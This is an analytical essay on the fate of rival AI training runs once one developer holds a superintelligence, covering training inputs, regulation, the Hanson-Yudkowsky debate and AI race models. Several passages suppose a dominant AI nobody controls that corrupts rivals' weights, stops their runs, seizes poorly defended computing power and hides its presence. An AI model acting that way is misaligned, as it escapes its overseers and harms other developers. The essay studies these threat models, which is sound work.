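# What happens to rival AI training runs once one superintelligent system dominates

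## What a training run needs, and the ways a rival's run can end

AI developers produce new models through training runs, which are computations that take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. At any moment, several developers have runs under way that will finish at different times. Suppose developer A already has a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, while developers B and C are each halfway through training one. B and C have already paid for their chips and promised their investors a return.

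People who have thought about this disagree widely. B and C might finish a few months late and find that coming second hardly matters. A might buy them. A government might order them to stop, or A's system might break into their data centres and stop the runs. The question matters long before anyone builds such a system, because developers act now on what they expect to happen to the loser. A laboratory has much more reason to skip a month of safety testing if it thinks second place means closure than if it expects to catch up by spring or join the winner on decent terms.

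### What a run consumes

A training run turns its inputs into *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. If a run loses any one input for long enough, it produces the weights too late to matter or not at all.

Chips are the most visible input. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. The article also gives an estimate that a run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would need at least 200,000 chips. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of models and data centres, was xAI's Grok 4, which used about half that many operations, roughly 5 × 10^26.

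Governments that want to control AI tend to start with chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why. Big clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, states can deny buyers advanced chips through export controls and licences, and inspectors can count operations. An export control hinders B's next run but does little to one already under way on chips that B owns. If B rents its chips from a cloud company, that company can end the run the same day.

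Electricity costs little compared with a training run's other inputs, but it is just as indispensable. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that, for the models whose full development cost it broke down, energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the total, against 47 to 64 percent for computing hardware and 29 to 49 percent for research staff, including their equity. An input's share of the cost is therefore a poor guide to whether losing it would end a run. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). New power and cooling equipment takes years to arrive, so a developer that loses its grid connection can't simply buy another.

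The same cluster costs three to five billion dollars. Few developers can pay for that out of sales, so they depend on backers who may change their minds once A has won. Judging by a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, financing did not look like the immediate obstacle in August 2026. But in June, Epoch found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Companies in that position need to borrow, and lenders will ask what a half-trained model is worth when a better one already exists.

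B's staff can quit, or A can hire them. Governments also affect the supply of staff. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* describes a $100,000 fee on new petitions for American skilled-worker visas, and a suspension of green-card filings by Microsoft and others in October 2026. Data is harder to take away during a run because B already has its copy, though a court could forbid B to use it.

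Legal permission used to be an input that developers could ignore. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but a developer that meets them may carry on. The United States has moved closer to requiring a permit. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the administration's arrangement a licensing system in all but name, whose text the government had not published by October 2026.

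The last requirement is that the weights stay secure during the run. A thief who copies them doesn't end B's run, but removes most of the commercial reason for it. An intruder who quietly alters them can do more damage, because B may spend months training a model that turns out to be useless. A has the same weakness, and if its weights leak, B and C can run the copy without finishing their own training runs, provided they have enough chips.

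A run needs all of these inputs until it finishes, and runs have grown longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has risen about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and calculated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. In a simplified version of the calculation, a developer with a fixed finishing date can start early and compute for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the same money each year, so a year's delay gives about 4.05 times as much effective computation per day. The total effective computation from a run of *t* years is then proportional to *t* × 4.05^(−*t*). This is greatest when *t* = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch's median.

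A superintelligence at A could change this calculation. Suppose its discoveries spread, and algorithms everywhere began to improve tenfold a year. The best length for a run would fall to about 4.6 months, and B, halfway through a nine-month run, might do better to scrap it and start again with the newer methods. So a run can end without anyone attacking it, and its developer can still compete.

### Stopped, absorbed, starved or continued

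A rival's run is *stopped* when someone with the power to do so ends it against the developer's will. The mildest way to do this is by law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American proposals, none of them law as of early December 2026, that would let a regulator block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much the developer puts into building them. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is long enough for two consecutive nine-month runs.

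Other proposals would restrict the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers that submit to oversight accumulate the chips for a frontier run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers a cap on how many chips can work together, but acknowledges that a developer might evade it by splitting one large run into pieces that each stay under the limit.

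Force and sabotage are harsher ways to end a rival's run. Soldiers could occupy B's data centre, or A's system could corrupt the weights in C's. Losing one run would set a rival back by months unless it lost its chips too. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. A may also have rivals it doesn't know about. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take something close to worldwide surveillance, as The Independent reported in *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it was building the technology, but the difficulty is real. Even after police closed the two known laboratories, A would have to keep new ones from opening indefinitely.

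A rival is *absorbed* when its people, chips or weights pass into the leader's project or a common one. B's owners might sell to A or merge with it. A government might seize C's data centre for a national programme. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023, raised the possibility of a project set up by major governments that many existing efforts would join. The AI systems might also negotiate a deal themselves, with B's system giving up the contest in return for a share of future resources from A's. That would require B's system to be capable enough to bargain and free enough to keep its side of the deal, which a half-trained model probably is not.

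A run is *starved* when nobody forbids it but B can no longer sustain it. A sells for a few cents what B sells for a dollar, B's customers leave, the next round of investment falls through, and the cloud company rents B's chips to A. A chip shortage can have some of these effects even without a dominant rival. Transformer attributed a lull in the growth of training runs partly to companies running out of chips. Computing capacity is already unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A developer confined to the smaller site could still train models, but would have trouble training the same models at the same time as a developer using the larger one.

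The remaining possibility is that the run is *continued*, and B catches up with where A was. This is what usually happens today. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had told employees that a coming model had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would move ahead again soon after.

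*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns could make this pattern persist. If each further multiplication of computing power brings a smaller improvement, the developer with the larger budget gains less and less from it, and poorer developers end up with models nearly as good. The argument depends on returns continuing to diminish, and an AI that found a much better way to build AI could break that assumption. The paper itself cautions that methods now in development could change how people build AI.

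### When being ahead becomes dominance

Whether B gets to continue depends on how far ahead A is. A's *lead* is the time B needs to reach A's present capability. The *capability gap* is how much more capable A's system is than B's at a given moment. The gap can grow while the lead stays constant, though people often use the terms interchangeably. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a six-month lead makes A's algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as B's. If they become a hundred times as efficient each year, the same lead makes A's ten times as efficient.

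Progress on that scale is called an *intelligence explosion*. AI takes over the research that improves AI, and each better AI does that research faster. Wang gave a version of this idea in November 2026, arguing that AI could soon automate AI research because it demands much less intellect than the hardest mathematics AI was by then attempting (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, however long that takes. If it took a few days, B and C would still be halfway through their runs, whereas a takeoff lasting decades would give them time for dozens more.

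The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms for the dominance that may result. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, though the holder may decline to use it. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that a singleton can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation.

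A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, could be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, so the word doesn't imply tyranny or a machine ruler. Any kind of singleton could leave room for a great variety of independent people pursuing their own ends. Bostrom thought some singleton was more likely than not in the long run, partly because he read history as a progression from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, which is a weak basis for a forecast. His description of the mechanism is more relevant to B and C. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up, above all in technologies that matter to its security. Training a second superintelligence is surely one of those, so a leader with that much power could choose whether to let B and C continue.

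### A company, a state, or an AI that nobody controls

The leader's choice depends heavily on what kind of leader it is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew part of this distinction in September 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said AI progress could end in catastrophe if humanity lost control to AI or if extraordinary power gathered in too few hands, and he warned against concentrating that power in either a single laboratory or a single country.

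If A, the leader, is a company, it can outbid B for chips and engineers, undercut B's prices, or buy B outright, so its rivals will mostly run out of resources or be acquired. A has no lawful authority to close a competitor, so it must either persuade a government to do it or commit a crime. A government that understood what A had built might prefer to take A over, and A's owners would then lose control too.

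A state can ban rival training runs. Within its borders, it can license one developer and shut down the rest, or merge them all. Abroad, it can apply its laws to suppliers more easily than to laboratories, and once it has cut off the supply of chips, it can only negotiate, threaten or use force. What happens to B and C then depends on their nationality. If B is a domestic firm, it may become part of the national project, with its staff still employed and its owners compensated. If C is foreign, the same government may regard C's run as a military danger.

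If nobody controls the dominant AI, A's own staff and shareholders are among those who have lost. The AI would not have to answer to investors or voters. It would treat B's and C's runs according to its own goals, and a run that might produce an equally capable AI with different goals would threaten most goals it could have. It could stop the runs, or wait and bargain with the AIs they produce. B and C might not find out which it had chosen. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent singleton could make its presence almost undetectable in daily life. A developer whose runs kept failing would look for a software fault first.

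No one has shown that a superintelligence exists. Elon Musk used the term loosely in November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported Wang's view that superintelligence was approaching. In a statement at the end of November, OpenAI also described it as still to come.

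The evidence about B and C therefore consists of mathematical models, written scenarios, analogies with earlier technologies and weapons, and the way laboratories behave now. Only the last is direct observation, and it comes from companies that are nearly level. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195*, in November 2026, that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tied on one general index of capability. How near-equals behave may be a poor guide to how they would behave after one of them has won, but it is better evidence of how the prospect of losing affects a developer beforehand. OpenAI said that its pause in training its most capable models that September came at "a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

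## The first dispute over whether one project would outrun the rest, 1965 to 2008

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could improve itself far beyond human ability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

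Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on it. But his argument covers only one builder. If developer A finishes its machine in January and developer B finishes in March, B's machine can also design better machines, so by Good's reasoning B gets its own intelligence explosion two months later. Whether those two months matter depends on how fast A's machines improve in the meantime, whether B can copy them, and whether A lets B finish.

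The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought rivals into the discussion in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought bans would fail, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that anyone who forbids it lets someone else get there first. His argument explains why a trailing project would keep going while another is ahead, but it doesn't cover what the trailing project could still gain after the leader finishes.

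Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about whether one AI project would outrun the rest in a series of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap to overwhelming ability.

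Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their posts suggests. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few events in history would compare with it. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

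### Yudkowsky's runaway project

People have improved their tools for thousands of years with brains that have hardly changed. In Yudkowsky's view, each invention helps with later inventions but does little to improve the inventor's mind. An AI that understood its own design could improve its own mind, and would then be better at finding the next improvement.

Whether an AI's self-improvement takes off depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compared it with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. If each splitting atom causes slightly less than one more to split, on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile, the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. An AI might improve itself for a long time with disappointing results and then, after one more modest advance, improve rapidly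 over weeks or even hours.

Crossing that threshold wouldn't help much if most of the relevant progress still happened elsewhere. Yudkowsky gave the example of a firm that creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses. If the firm becomes 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by half a percent. By the same arithmetic, a firm that created half of its own progress would gain 25 percent. He therefore expected a runaway only from a project that did most of the work itself, with an AI doing the thinking that would otherwise take an industry of engineers.

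A tiny lead could then matter a great deal. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a scenario he didn't expect to happen, in which several teams race to run human minds as software at ten thousand times human speed. A fifty-minute lead would give a team almost a year of extra thinking time, and a one-day lead would give it 27 years.

On this view, B's unfinished project soon becomes irrelevant because A's system surpasses B's AI while B is still testing it for release. A has little reason to buy the half-built AI, but it may want B's computers, since Yudkowsky noted that an AI could take over poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs.

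A might also stop B deliberately, even if A meant well. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky accepted that an all-powerful winner need not be a tyrant, but he thought any good future needed some way to stop people from doing certain terrible things with their computers. A well-meaning A would have as much reason as a ruthless one to end B's project if it might produce a dangerous AI.

### Hanson's leaky economy

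Hanson doubted that a few brilliant ideas could put one project so far ahead of the rest. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, which he said work well mostly by getting lots of details right. Nobody therefore expects a planner to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build a new version of New York that is suddenly worth many times the old one.

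Hanson found support in the career of Douglas Lenat, who had built Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified itself. Lenat concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson thought this reasoning was plausible. If Lenat was right, what AIs most lacked was knowledge, which other firms could also gather, buy or copy. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and its knowledge mostly fake.

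Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best firm pulls ahead. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when earlier wins help a firm win again. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards that let them use what leaks, and when firms need inputs from one another.

His own scenario involved *emulations*, software copies of particular human brains, which he expected to arrive before AI designed from scratch. He thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would draw enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first team to make an emulation work might not be the first to sell one or make one cheap.

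B's project therefore keeps its value, and A's success may add to it by showing B's investors that the project is feasible. If B has bet on a different method, it may have to retool and lose the current version of its system, but it could still survive as a competitor. It could also become a supplier, selling A components or services that A would rather buy than build. Hanson said the leader might hire assassins or governments to slow the others down, but he thought its main task would be to make its product cheaper.

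Econlib later sided with Hanson on what would happen if superintelligence came at all, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, gave a more damaging reply. He argued that a team with a cheap, working emulation needn't sell it. The team could buy up much of the world's computing hardware, copy a few loyal experts by the million, and set the copies to improving the next version. B would then lack chips even if it knew exactly how A had done it.

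The economist James Miller, another guest, answered part of this by arguing that B could raise all the money it wanted, however far behind it was, if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman replied that this holds only while contracts and property are secure. A lender who thinks A will soon be beyond the reach of any court has no reason to finance B, so B could run out of money before A took any action against it. I find it hard to see how Hanson's competitive economy survives if lenders come to believe, with Yudkowsky, that one project will outrun the rest.

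### What the analogies can bear

Nobody could settle the question by experiment, so both men argued from history. Yudkowsky's favourite example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet chimpanzees don't build cities. He took this as evidence that a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in results.

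Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell so far behind because they couldn't copy humans' advances. Useful genes don't cross between species, whereas people imitate and talk to each other, so inventions spread. Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install an AI's improved way of thinking in their own head. That is true, but it concerns people falling behind AIs, and B has its own AI in which it could install the improvement. To show that B would fall behind as chimpanzees did, Yudkowsky also needed his claim that different AI projects would have too little in common to use each other's advances.

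Hanson preferred farming and industry as comparisons. He saw history as long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From this he projected that the next jump would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and became very powerful, but other countries copied its methods and grew rich as well.

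These cases show that growth can speed up enormously without one owner capturing all of it. They are a poor guide to the next jump because they are few and because people did the inventing in both farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that one shouldn't extend a trend past the point where its cause changes. Hanson himself estimated a 25 to 50% chance that the pattern would break.

His forecast is also a problem for his own side. When progress is faster, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability. If A's capability doubled every month and B copied everything six months late, B would have less than 2 percent as much. B can avoid falling that far behind only if copying speeds up along with everything else, or if B can buy access to A's latest system. Hanson saw that timing was crucial. He found it hardest to believe Yudkowsky's claim that growth would be too fast for other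 teams to react.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued over Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson asked why the team's tools hadn't let it get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the tools made typing and editing easier but left the hard thinking to the same human brains.

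Engelbart's failure is good evidence that foresight and clever tools aren't enough for one project to outrun the rest. It doesn't show what happens when the tool does the thinking, and Engelbart wasn't trying to keep his inventions to himself. A lasting advantage can make a firm very rich without putting its competitors out of business. Yudkowsky also mentioned Warren Buffett, whose company had earned unusually high returns for decades without taking over the economy.

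### The industry that followed

Yudkowsky had asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society. The leading AI projects turned out to depend on expensive data centres and outside suppliers. Several firms train similar systems by similar methods, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. These developments fit Hanson's picture of leaks, shared methods and dependence on suppliers much better than Yudkowsky's picture of isolated projects with little in common.

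Hanson wrongly expected emulations to come first, and trusted the older AI researchers who thought success with designed systems was many decades away. No one has emulated a human brain, while designed systems already do work he expected to come later. Cyc didn't become the foundation for those systems, either. Modern models do need vast knowledge, as Lenat said, but they acquire it by training on text. That supports neither his method of entering facts by hand nor Yudkowsky's hope for a few deep insights into the design of minds.

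Yudkowsky was right to treat AI's contribution to AI research as central. AI systems now write code and help run experiments at the laboratories that build them. Those laboratories also probably create far more than 1 percent of the progress they use, which by his arithmetic makes a runaway easier for them than it was for Engelbart.

So far people still direct the research, and the leading firms remain close together. That is evidence against the exact event on which Hanson and Yudkowsky gave odds, since today's systems are neither hand-coded nor nearly powerless, and the world has had years of warning. It is much weaker evidence against a later runaway, because Yudkowsky's mechanism allows for a long period of ordinary progress below the threshold, during which rivals would stay close. A better test will come if AI takes over most of the research at several laboratories. If B still catches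 up within months, Hanson's mechanism will have worked under the conditions in which Yudkowsky expected it to fail.

The need for capital could help either side. It makes A depend on suppliers who also sell to B, but it also lets a leader hold B back by buying most of the chips, even if it keeps nothing secret.

### When developers expect the winner to take everything

Hanson worried that talk of a decisive race could create one. If A believes that B will use a victory to crush everyone else, A will stop sharing and prepare to fight, and B will take those preparations as proof that A would do the same. He warned that a project that announced a plan for its AI to take over the world could start a serious conflict even if its AI couldn't do it.

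Yudkowsky thought that whether one developer could dominate depended on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, one developer can pull ahead, but only if the others stop sharing. If it has cliffs, somebody gets the chance to dominate however much developers share. The self-fulfilling fear Hanson described could therefore decide the outcome only in the somewhat steep case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology fit that case and that AI progress had cliffs.

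No firm in the present industry appears to have suddenly pulled far ahead yet. The leading firms keep their best weights secret and their rivals still catch up, which suggests either that progress is smooth or that leaks spread what the firms don't share. If leaks keep the firms level, better security at A would also make A more likely to end up far ahead of the rest.

Miller had already considered how the fear of losing could undermine safety. He expected governments to spend trillions once they realised what cheap emulations would mean, and imagined the American and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slowed down to make the technology safe, but each would be better off taking huge risks to improve its odds of winning, whatever the other did. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the American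 military would feel able to go slowly, but he doubted this would happen because China was growing so fast.

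## The 2013 race model and why a close contest lowers safety

Five years after Miller described his two militaries, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned that kind of contest into a mathematical model. The model gives an exact but very simplified account of how the loser's expected fate affects the winner's safety. Researchers have since extended or disputed it in many later models of AI races.

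### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some ability to build it and gives up some speed for safety, and the fastest team wins. The model needs five symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Each team gets its own value at random.
- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) is the highest capability a team can have. Every value of *c* from 0 to *µ* is equally likely.
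- *s* is the level of precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- *e* is *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe.

The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

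A team's enmity, *e*, is what it loses by coming second instead of first, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead of a safe win. A developer can therefore have high enmity without disliking anyone. B's *e* may be close to 1 if it expects A to close it down, and is lower if it expects to catch up or to share in A's gains. A developer that dreads the disaster more also has a lower *e*, even if its prospects in second place are no better.

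### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose A's capability exceeds B's by *D*, and both know it. A chooses precautions *s*, and B has two possible replies.

B can overtake A only by taking fewer precautions to make up the gap, so it cuts them to just under *s* − *D*. Its AI is then safe with that probability, which is also B's expected payoff because a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0.

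B can also let A win. A's AI is safe with probability *s*, and B then gets 1 − *e*, so B's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.

B holds back if losing pays at least as well as overtaking:

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

A wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the case in which all teams know each other's capabilities.

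Take a lead of 0.1, which means that a tenth of full precautions would use up A's whole advantage in speed.

| B's enmity *e* | A's precautions *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, B expects 0.3 whether it overtakes or holds back. If A raised its precautions to 0.5, B could win with just under 0.4 but would get only 0.375 by losing. B would therefore overtake, and the world would get the less careful team's AI.

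A has the same lead in all three rows, and the chance of disaster falls from 90 percent to zero solely because B expects to fare better if it loses. When *e* is 1, A can give up no more than its lead for the sake of safety, but when *e* is lower it can give up more, because B would rather lose to a careful A than win recklessly. A therefore has a selfish reason to make losing bearable for B by promising to share its gains or offering a merger, but this works only if B believes the offer during the race.

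The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure a laboratory's lead in units of precautions. The derivation also has a weak point, because it assumes B can see A's precautions and respond. If both choose at once, the same rules allow a worse outcome, in which B drops all precautions, A has to settle for *s* = *D* to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent however low B's enmity is. A sensible B with *e* below 1 would have no good reason to do this, since winning without precautions would guarantee the disaster, but A has to trust that B is sensible.

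### More teams and more knowledge

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams draw their capabilities at random, and the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams, *n*, grows. A smaller gap leaves the leading team less room to take precautions without being overtaken. With known capabilities, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

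They also found what they called "the curse of too much information", which surprised them. They compared three situations. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody's known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
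|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never less safe than the alternatives, because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would decide the race. Usually it wouldn't, and the cut would only make the team's own AI more dangerous. Teams that discover they are nearly level know that a small cut would decide the race, so they have more reason to make one.

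Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. It can then win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which can happen even when both are strong. In the last row of the table, knowing everyone's capability is safer because *µ* and *e* are both low. There, teams that know only their own capability are all weak enough to take risks, while a leader that knows it is ahead can take fewer.

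For the same reason, adding teams can sometimes lower the risk, though it usually raises it. If *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent at *µ* = 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 percent at *µ* = 5. When skill matters that much, it is very unlikely that all five teams are weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant of where they stood. Developers knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Laboratories now publish test results for their released models within weeks of one another, and the leaders are nearly level. This brings them closer to the most dangerous case in the 2013 model, in which everyone's capability is known and the lead is small.

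### When the faster team might still lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each team a probability of winning that rises with its lead. How steeply it rises depends on a number called *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2 and over 99 percent if it is 50.

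They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions then improves a side's odds of winning by more. They also found that the curse of information applies less generally than it had seemed. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less, but those who are close cut their precautions drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, a race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each side knows only its own.

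The atomic bomb is the paper's best example of harmful ignorance. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay so scientists could do more calculations. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

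It is hard to tell which case superintelligence fits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as each new language model has been so far. If superintelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet, luck will matter more, and openness about capabilities would probably help.

Luck also changes how a trailing team behaves. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer, because a team too far behind can't win on acceptable terms. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, two states may learn more about a technology, and each chooses to wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A state that is behind can gamble on an immature version and might win.

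A race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. The laggard then cuts corners because it expects to lose everything if it doesn't try to win, whereas if it had caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it waits, and a close race is more dangerous, as in the 2013 model.

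Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety technology can increase the total danger. In one example, with *e* at 0.3, both states hold back as long as deploying their most powerful version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 percent. If researchers get that risk below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it, and the total danger rises. Reducing enmity never raises the minimum risk in their model, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged.

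### One winner, one disaster

Armstrong and colleagues' model ends when the first team finishes. It includes no decision about B's half-finished run and represents B's fate only by the number 1 − *e*. That works well enough if A buys B or shuts it down. But if B continues and finishes a few months later, its AI could also cause a disaster, and A's precautions do nothing to make that AI safe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a version in which the loser also affects the risk. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Letting losers continue therefore makes second place more attractive, which lowers enmity, but also leaves another run that could go wrong. Giving the loser a share of the gains in return for stopping avoids that added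 risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain between states, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster harms every competitor. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which each company bears only its own risk. A company moves forward 1 step in a safe round and 1.5 in an unsafe one, and the company that is ahead at the end wins a prize. Each unsafe round raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings, but its rival keeps whatever it has earned.

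If a failure by A ruined only A, B would still get 1 − *e*, the same as if A succeeded. A could then take precautions of up to 1 − *e* + *D* before B had a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.25, that limit is 0.85, compared with 0.4 when failure is shared, so the chance of failure falls from 60 to 15 percent. With enmity of 1, the limit is the same in both cases because B gets nothing unless it wins. The shared version fits an AI that escapes everyone's control better, while the private version better fits a faulty product that loses its maker's customers.

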